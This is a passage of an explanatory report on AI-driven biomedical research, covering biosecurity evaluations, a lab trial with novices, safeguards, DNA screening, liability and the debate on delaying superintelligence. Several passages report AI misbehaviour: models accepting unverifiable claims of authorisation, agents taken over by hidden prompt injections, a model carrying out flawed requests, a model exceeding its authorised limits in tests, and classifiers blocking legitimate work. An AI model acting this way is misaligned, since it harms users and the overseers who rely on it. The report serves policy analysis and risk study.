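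Anthropic (2026) reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Expert testers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise in the field did not notice. By October the company was also treating Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, as having reached CB-1, so the ability to help with known weapons is no longer limited to the most expensive models.

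The weaknesses that keep these models below CB-2 would also hold them back in medical research. Amodei's powerful AI would outperform Nobel Prize winners in biology. A model that capable could almost certainly replace a leading weapons specialist, so anyone who builds the virtual biologist he describes should expect it to cross CB-2.

One of Anthropic's tests shows how closely the benefit and the danger are linked. It paired six biologists with experts in using AI and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Independent experts estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, about 36 times as long. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five pairs and the newer Mythos 5.1, the pairs with a specialist did slightly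 better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)). The groups were small, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

Both companies judge their own models. Anthropic pays outside experts to test its models, but it writes the thresholds itself and one of its own officers makes the final decision. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the CB-2 threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but a model now meets it only if it can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. But its finding that Mythos 5 could help expert teams sounds closer to the old definition, so the change may have affected the result. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted how much the judgement depends on tests run by people and called for independent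 risk assessments.

### A trial with 153 novices

Most evidence about biological risk comes from written tests, which cannot show whether someone could carry out the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

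The participants' tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus of the kind that carries genes in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) succeeded, so AI made no detectable difference.

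In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. People with AI also generally got further through the protocols. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it.

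So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rates, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would still have detected the effect of an AI that turned most novices into competent virologists.

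The models did not have the usual filters for dangerous requests, so filters can't explain the result. Part of the explanation is that the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices would have had difficulty noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because keeping cells free of contamination is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

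The result may not apply to experts, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, users with more expertise got more out of the model. The trial also does not show what would happen if AI agents controlled laboratory robots. A person working with such agents would need far less of the manual skill, such as handling liquids, that the novices had to learn. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to tools that automate laboratory work.

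The models are also more than a year old. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also use classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of danger and can block them in real time. Anthropic uses one set of classifiers to stop its models from helping with known weapons. Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 have a broader set that also restricts help with advanced biology that has legitimate uses.

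Refusals can fail when a user lies convincingly. According to Anthropic's September report, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Classifiers provide a second barrier, but users keep looking for ways past them, so Anthropic pays people who find and report weaknesses. Neither barrier is much use if someone steals the model's weights and runs it elsewhere. Anthropic thinks a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5 without its biological safeguards. Anyone can download an open model, such as Kimi K2.6, and run it without the developer's filters.

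Classifiers can also block far more legitimate requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose the 200,000 people who use ChatGPT each week for advanced life science make 20 requests each, and ten of those people are planning an attack. A classifier that caught 95 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the rest would stop 190 dangerous requests and about 40,000 legitimate ones. The legitimate users would lose some time, but most could rephrase the question or ask a colleague.

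Agents would be blocked more often because they make many more requests. At the same error rate, an agent that made 1,000 requests during a project would be blocked about ten times. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers Fable 5's new classifiers goes automatically to an older Opus model. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default, so an unattended agent could stop work unless its programmers had arranged for another model to take over. That weaker model would then do part of the research, and scientists would need to know which part. Anthropic acknowledges that it put wide coverage ahead of precision to release Fable 5 sooner.

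The Belfer Center describes developers' safeguards as mostly voluntary. A California law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Neither law specifies which biology questions a model must refuse.

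### Access for vetted researchers

To reduce the burden on scientists, developers relax restrictions for people they have checked. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their planned work. A separate programme covers GPT-Rosalind, the model used to interpret the mouse brain atlas. OpenAI released it as a research preview in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026)). Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted individuals and organisations access to Mythos 5.1 with fewer biological restrictions.

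OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers advanced models to selected developers and government partners that work on preventing, detecting or responding to biological threats. The same abilities that worry Anthropic could help these groups design a test or a vaccine sooner, though a vaccine would still have to go through trials.

Vetting is easiest for a large university or drug company with a compliance office. A small company, an independent scientist or a laboratory in a poorer country may find it harder to prove that its work is legitimate, even if it is just as valuable. A month's wait for approval matters little in a ten-year drug programme but a great deal during an outbreak.

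These programmes are too new to have a public record of failures, but vetted people have misused biology before. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. An identity check would not have excluded him, because he was a respected specialist in the field. A developer therefore has to keep monitoring what approved users do. Some companies will resist this because their research is confidential.

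Someone outside the organisation may also be able to take control of its agents by hiding instructions in a web page or document that they read. Anthropic reports that in one set of tests, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5.5 and 7.1 per cent against Haiku 5.5. A hospital's agents might read thousands of outside documents a day. It would be safer to give access to sensitive biology only to the few agents that need it.

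Developers run these programmes under their own terms, and US law does not appear to say who should qualify.

### Checks at automated laboratories

An automated laboratory that takes orders over the internet could let someone run experiments without the skills or equipment to do them. The laboratory can ask customers who they are, what they are trying to do and whether their institution has approved the work. It can also refuse certain organisms and materials. Its staff usually load the supplies, so they have a chance to notice something suspicious.

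There is little public evidence about how well such checks work. A laboratory may know its customer well but understand only a small part of the customer's project. When an agent places the order, the laboratory also needs to know which person or organisation the agent is acting for, and whether anyone there has seen the request.

Checking each customer once would add days to a project that lasts months. Checking every order by hand would take much more work, so laboratories could approve routine materials automatically and send only unusual requests to a specialist. Most work on ageing uses common cell lines and ordinary drugs, so it would rarely need a specialist's review.

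According to Legis1 (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reported in July 2026 that the only federal law enforcing biological safety and security is the one behind the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Federal guidance and the industry's own rules cover much of the rest, but AI can now help run experiments with little human oversight.

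### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely buy custom DNA. US policy quoted by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes such material as a critical building block of biomedical research. Many suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. If they find a match, they check whether the customer has a good reason to order it. According to the supplier Eurofins Genomics, the requirements of the 2024 US framework include screening sequences and customers, storing data and reporting.

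Screening DNA orders protects against AI misuse even if the model's own safeguards fail, because a design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it. But in 2024, MIT researchers reported using simple tricks to get several suppliers to send them DNA fragments from the 1918 influenza virus. The main industry group, whose members agree to screen orders, covers only about 80 per cent of the market. Laboratories can also make DNA themselves on benchtop machines.

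AI protein design software can change a protein's sequence a great deal while trying to preserve its function, so a dangerous protein may no longer resemble anything on a supplier's list. Microsoft Research and its partners found that screening software missed many such designs. They worked with the software's makers to improve it before publishing their findings in *Science* in October 2025. The improved versions caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

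Screening is a fairly small burden on legitimate researchers. Suppose agents order 1,000 genes a day, 1 per cent of the orders trigger an alert, and a specialist needs an hour to resolve each one. Two people could handle the ten alerts, and the other 990 orders would go ahead without delay. Researchers who study dangerous viruses would have more of their orders held up, and alerts would become more frequent if suppliers widened their lists to catch AI-designed proteins.

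US rules on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids have been uncertain since 2025. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to the 2024 framework. That framework required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not bind customers without federal money. In May 2025 an executive order gave agencies 90 days to revise or replace it. More than a year later, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether they had done so. In September 2026 the government's page for ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still listed the new version as forthcoming. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

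Several groups want the United States to make screening compulsory. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for a law requiring suppliers to screen orders and keep records (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). AEI, a Washington think tank, has published an argument that a universal rule would help responsible American companies, because suppliers that refused to screen would lose access to the world's largest market. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that the 2024 framework let suppliers vouch for their own compliance, and proposed that independent assessors test them. Independent testing seems sensible, since the MIT researchers found the weaknesses by placing orders, not by reading the suppliers' policies.

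### Accidents without bad intentions

An agent trying to cure a disease can still propose something dangerous. Experts testing Mythos 5.1 found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses and yields that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans. A tenfold error may only waste a plate in a small test on cells, but it could start a fire in a large chemical reaction.

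LabSafety Bench, developed by a team led from the University of Notre Dame, tests how well AI models identify hazards in realistic laboratory situations and predict what could go wrong. None of the 19 models in the published results scored above 70 per cent at identifying hazards. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A high score would not be enough, because an agent also has to act on what it knows. Outside testers reported that Mythos 5 often noticed scientific flaws in a request but carried it out anyway. An agent might likewise know that two chemicals react violently and still include both in a protocol because the user asked for them. Testers should also give agents flawed protocols and record whether the agents stop.

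Robots can make experiments safer by keeping people away from hazardous materials, and they don't get tired or skip steps. But a large programme could have more accidents than an ordinary laboratory even if each experiment were much safer. Suppose 1,000 agents order 24,000 experiments a day, 1 in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, and automatic checks catch 95 per cent of the errors. One dangerous experiment would get through about every eight days. In a laboratory where 20 people each start one experiment a day and 1 in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, there would be one dangerous experiment every 50 days.

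The program that vetted GPT-5's designs at Ginkgo rejected those that the robots could not carry out, but a feasible experiment can still be dangerous. A safety check would need to look at the combination of chemicals, the quantities, the temperature and the organisms. Automated laboratories could build limits on many of these into the equipment, so that agents could not override them.

### Who answers for an experiment that no person designed

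Suppose a drug company's AI agent designs a reaction and gets a quantity wrong. A commercial laboratory's robots carry it out, and the reaction injures a technician. An AI model is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued or punished. Responsibility has to fall on the laboratory, the drug company or the model's developer.

In most countries, the laboratory has a duty as an employer to keep its staff safe, whoever or whatever designed the experiment. It may be able to recover some of its costs from the drug company, depending on their contract. A claim against the developer would be harder, because the drug company chose the task and the tools, and the developer would probably have warned that the model makes mistakes. From 9 December 2026, new European Union rules will treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will be able to claim compensation from the maker of an AI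 system without proving negligence, but will generally still have to show that the system was defective and caused the injury.

These rules determine who pays after an accident. Preventing one requires someone who has the authority to stop the experiment and knows enough to see why it should stop. In an ordinary laboratory, that is usually the lead scientist, who knows the project and signs the safety forms. With thousands of agents, the person who signs the forms may never have seen the experiment.

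A programme could require a named scientist to approve any experiment that involves infectious organisms, highly toxic chemicals or large quantities. Other experiments would go ahead within preset limits, and the company that runs the agents could accept responsibility for them in advance.

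## Whether to use narrower AI or go more slowly

Ways to deal with the dangers of powerful AI include adding safeguards, building it later, and using more specialised AI for medicine instead of general agents. The main objection to the last two is that people are dying now.

### The cost of a year's delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 60 million a year, most of them from diseases that become more common with age. If powerful AI would prevent those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. But powerful AI might also kill everyone, for example if people lost control of it, and a delay would give researchers time to make that less likely.

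A simple break-even compares the two. With 8.2 billion people alive, a year's delay saves more lives than it costs if:

8.2 billion × cut in the risk of killing everyone > 60 million

The risk must therefore fall by more than about 0.73 percentage points to justify the wait. A cut from 5 to 4 per cent would be enough, but a cut to 4.5 per cent would not. A year of safety research would need to remove nearly three-quarters of the original risk for someone who puts it at 1 per cent, but only about a seventieth for someone who puts it at 50 per cent.

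The calculation assumes that AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, but slower cures wouldn't necessarily change the result. Suppose yearly deaths fell from 60 million by 6 million every year, reaching zero after a decade. A year's delay would push the whole decline back by a year and still add 60 million deaths.

The threshold falls if AI prevents only some deaths, or if delaying AI by a year delays treatments by less than a year. The second case seems likely in the early years, when laboratories and hospitals would still be busy with drugs already in development.

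Counting years of life can also lower the threshold. Suppose treatments would have given another ten years to each of the 60 million people who die during a one-year delay. Because of the delay, they would lose 600 million years of life in total. In a catastrophe, the average person would lose about 50 years (the 40 they could already expect plus the extra ten), or 410 billion years across the whole population. But if treatments gave everyone many centuries, each person who died during the delay would lose about as much as each victim of a catastrophe, and the threshold would return to 0.73 points.

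Counting future people lowers it further, because extinction would prevent them from being born and a short delay would not. The table uses 130 million births a year for the next century, or 100 million a year for the longer period.

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths | 0.73 |
| AI prevents half of deaths | 0.37 |
| The delay holds up treatments by only three months | 0.18 |
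| Treatments add ten years to each life | 0.15 |
| AI ends all deaths, and people born in the next century count | 0.28 |
| AI ends all deaths, and people born in the next million years count | 0.00006 |

Waiting also leaves people exposed to dangers other than AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a safe superhuman AI could prevent most other disasters, so delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is high relative to other risks, and to raise it otherwise. If each year of waiting carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction from another cause, the threshold for people now alive would rise to 0.83 points. For someone who counts a million years of future people, it would rise to about 0.1 points, nearly all of it due to the other disasters.

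### Bostrom's argument for haste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, surprised many readers with a paper that mostly favours speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

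His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97 per cent, because the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

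A second model allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. It gives the delay that maximises life expectancy:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of killing everyone if the launch happens now and r is the rate at which safety work lowers it. The yearly risk of death from ordinary causes is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table gives some of his results.

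| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, while very fast safety work will finish soon without a long delay.

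These results depend heavily on Bostrom's assumption that people with 40 years of life remaining face a constant 2.5 per cent risk of death each year. Only about 0.73 per cent of people die each year, because most deaths come late in life, so his model makes waiting look more than three times as deadly as it now is. With the current death rate, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year would be nearly 12 years instead of 8 months. That estimate is somewhat too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is probably closer to the right answer than Bostrom's.

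In more detailed versions of the model, valuing distant years less usually lengthens the best delay, while assuming that life will be better after the launch shortens it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it, so he suggests moving quickly until then and pausing before full deployment. In most of his scenarios with an initial risk of 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause lasts about four to 16 months.

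He warns that a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse another one when they needed it. Work might move to less careful countries or to military programmes. Chips could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. The pause might also never end. He thinks a developer that slowed down and used up its own lead over competitors would avoid many of these problems, but he says leads are now only a few months. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

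Bostrom finds that if effective treatments for ageing came without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. In his example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90 per cent, and a 50-year wait would then lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does now.

### Replies to Bostrom

Most critics accepted the arithmetic but objected to what it leaves out. Discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit said people want things that a count of healthy years doesn't capture, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. He also thought the surgery comparison left out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final choice and still want someone to work out the trade-offs.

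Another participant, habryka, rejected the focus on people now alive. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. If they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he gives the person-affecting view some weight but does not hold it as his overall position, and noted that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. The break-even table supports him on this point, because counting even the next century's births lowers the threshold by more than half.

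A third commenter argued that permanent servitude would be worse than extinction, and that a few powerful people might use an obedient AI to impose it on everyone else. Bostrom's model omits this possibility. Including it would make a risky launch less attractive, even to people who care only about themselves.

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, despite its caveats. Within days, Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarised it under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

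### How much safety a year could buy

Both calculations depend on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, and nobody has measured this. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) explores what would follow from one set of guesses. The scenario starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, developers take another 18 months to reach an AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work, and the chance of permanently losing control along the way is 75 per cent.

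Gan also considers a rule under which a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path up to a year late. In his scenario, this leaves a risk of 8 per cent. The loss from the delay is limited because computing power quadruples in a year. A developer that starts a year late can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use others for safety research. Its customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

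A second model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), gives an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if developers race and 6.7 per cent if they all pause for two years. If the final stage of development takes three years instead of 18 months, the same pause leaves a risk of 26.1 per cent. The agreement to pause also becomes harder to sustain over time. A rival that broke it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but less than six months after two years.

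In both models, the pause reduces the risk by far more than it needs to break even. But Gan takes the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, and fits the productivity of safety research to the same group's judgements. For someone who thinks the original risk is 1 per cent, a two-year delay that led to 120 million deaths would never be worthwhile, regardless of the models' results, because it could reduce the risk by at most one percentage point.

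### Medicine without general agents

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that medicine does not need powerful AI. If he is right, the choice between speed and safety is easier. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, broad generality and the ability to act on their own. Systems with only one or two of these, which he calls tool AI, are much easier to control. He wants governments to limit computing power so that nobody can build a system with all three.

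AlphaFold is the best example of a narrow AI tool. It predicts protein shapes extremely well, but does nothing else and pursues no goals. Its developers have published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which biologists use routinely.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a broader system, a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data and estimate how likely each is to be true. Another would use all the theories to answer questions with probabilities. For example, it might estimate a 12 per cent chance that blocking a certain protein would slow Alzheimer's disease. The system could also identify the experiment most likely to show which theory is right, but people would decide whether to run it. Bengio also wants to use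 such a system to check AI agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm.

The usual reply is that tools don't choose problems, run projects or invent new methods, all of which Amodei expects his virtual biologist to do. AlphaFold itself supports this reply, because people chose the problem and experimenters had spent decades working out the roughly 170,000 protein structures it learned from. Developers could also tell from a regular contest whether their predictions were improving. Research on ageing has no comparable data and no agreed measure of success. A general agent would lack these too, but it could at least plan how to obtain them.

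Tools may also turn into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will outperform tools because they can choose what to learn and which calculations to run, so competition will push developers to build them. A program can also turn a question-answering system into an agent, sometimes fairly easily, by repeatedly prompting it for the next step towards a goal and carrying out each step. A ban on agents would therefore need to cover how people use a model as well as how they train it.

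### Which kind of AI has produced results

So far, specialised models that people direct have the better record. In an early example, researchers at MIT used one to find halicin, a possible antibiotic they announced in 2020. They trained the model on about 2,300 chemicals to recognise those that stop bacteria growing, then used it to search a library of existing drugs. Halicin cured infections in mice, including one caused by bacteria that resist many antibiotics. The table compares this model with systems from earlier sections.

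| Result | Kind of AI | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib for lung scarring | Specialised models | Phase IIa trial in patients |
| Halicin against bacteria | Specialised model | Infected mice |
| Redesigned reprogramming proteins | Specialised model | Human cells |
| Ouabain for ageing | Agents searching existing data | Old mice |
| Ripasudil for vision loss | Agents, with people doing the experiments | Human cells |
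| Nanobodies against COVID-19 variants | Agents using specialised models | Binding tests |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to agents, which are several years newer, and the nanobody project shows that the two approaches can work together. But even the largest team of agents, Stanford's, needed little independence for its main task of reading tens of thousands of trial records. Each copy followed the same narrow instructions and then stopped, so running many copies of a model does not require letting any of them pursue long-term goals.

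A sensible compromise for now is to use specialised models and agents with fixed tasks and limited permissions. This would give up some discoveries, perhaps including the new techniques that Amodei thinks matter most. It would have much less effect on how long each drug takes to develop, because trials already take most of that time. If the tools produced even a modest treatment for ageing, then by Bostrom's reasoning it would be better to wait longer for superintelligence.

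### The 2026 pauses and calls to slow down

Some of those who promise the largest medical gains from AI now want slower progress. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By Gan's account, he argues that slower progress could allow a year or two for testing models, studying how they work internally, and making them pursue the goals their developers intend. He calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on pace, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

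If AI would end all deaths and the slowdown delayed every treatment equally, a two-year slowdown would lead to about 120 million more deaths. Amodei must therefore think either that the reduction in risk justifies this or that the medical harm would be much smaller. The second is plausible, because medical research could continue with existing models while the training of new ones slowed.

Companies had already paused some work after safety incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI suspended one kind of training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.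 It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters.

Companies made these short pauses in response to particular failures. Even if a two-week pause delayed every cure by two weeks, it would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Other leaders oppose a general slowdown. In September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

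A common argument against slowing down is that a rival would take the lead. Gan cites an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On that estimate, the leader could pause briefly on its own, but a longer pause would need an agreement between countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that such an agreement could be in each country's interest if governments believed that losing control of AI would be harmful enough.

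### Who takes the risk and who gets the treatments

People cannot opt out of a risk to all of humanity the way they can refuse to join a drug trial. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the statistician Olle Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and suggests that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority. He also criticises Amodei for insisting in *The Adolescence of Technology* that development must go on. Haggstrom guesses that most people would turn down the chance to live to 1,000 if it came with even a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

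How much a delay must reduce risk to be worth accepting depends on a person's age. If AI would end all deaths, a purely selfish 80-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying within a year should accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. For a healthy, equally selfish 20-year-old, whose chance of dying within a year is about 0.07 per cent, the threshold is about 0.07 points. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But many old people also care about their grandchildren, who would share the risk of catastrophe.

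Polling by the Future of Life Institute found that 64 per cent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* says a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and its October 2025 statement called for one until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". The institute's poll does not show how people would answer if waiting delayed a cure for their own disease, and Americans cannot consent on behalf of the rest of the world.

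Many people may not want the largest promised benefit, a much longer life. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of American adults said they would not want medical treatments that let them live to 120 or beyond. About two-thirds expected that only wealthy people would have access to such treatments, while 79 per cent thought everyone who wanted them should be able to get them.

The threshold also depends on who gets the treatments. High-income countries have about 1.4 billion people and roughly 13 million deaths a year. If new treatments reached only those countries at first, and a delay didn't change when the rest of the world got them, a year's delay would lead to about 13 million deaths instead of 60 million. The threshold would fall to about 0.16 percentage points, and most of the people exposed to the risk would not benefit during that period.

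Companies and governments can arrange wider access before a treatment is ready. In October 2024 Gilead licensed six manufacturers to make cheap versions of lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, for 120 mostly poorer countries. The FDA approved the drug for prevention eight months later. The generics are due in 2027 at about $40 per person a year, compared with a US list price of more than $28,000. However, the licences left out several middle-income countries, including Brazil.

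Donors can also promise to buy a product in advance, as they did in 2009 with 1.5 billion dollars for pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would commit to sharing extremely large profits, some of which could pay for treatments. A developer could also require anyone using its most capable models for drug research to license the resulting treatments cheaply. Such promises are easiest to obtain before anyone knows which company will own a valuable treatment.
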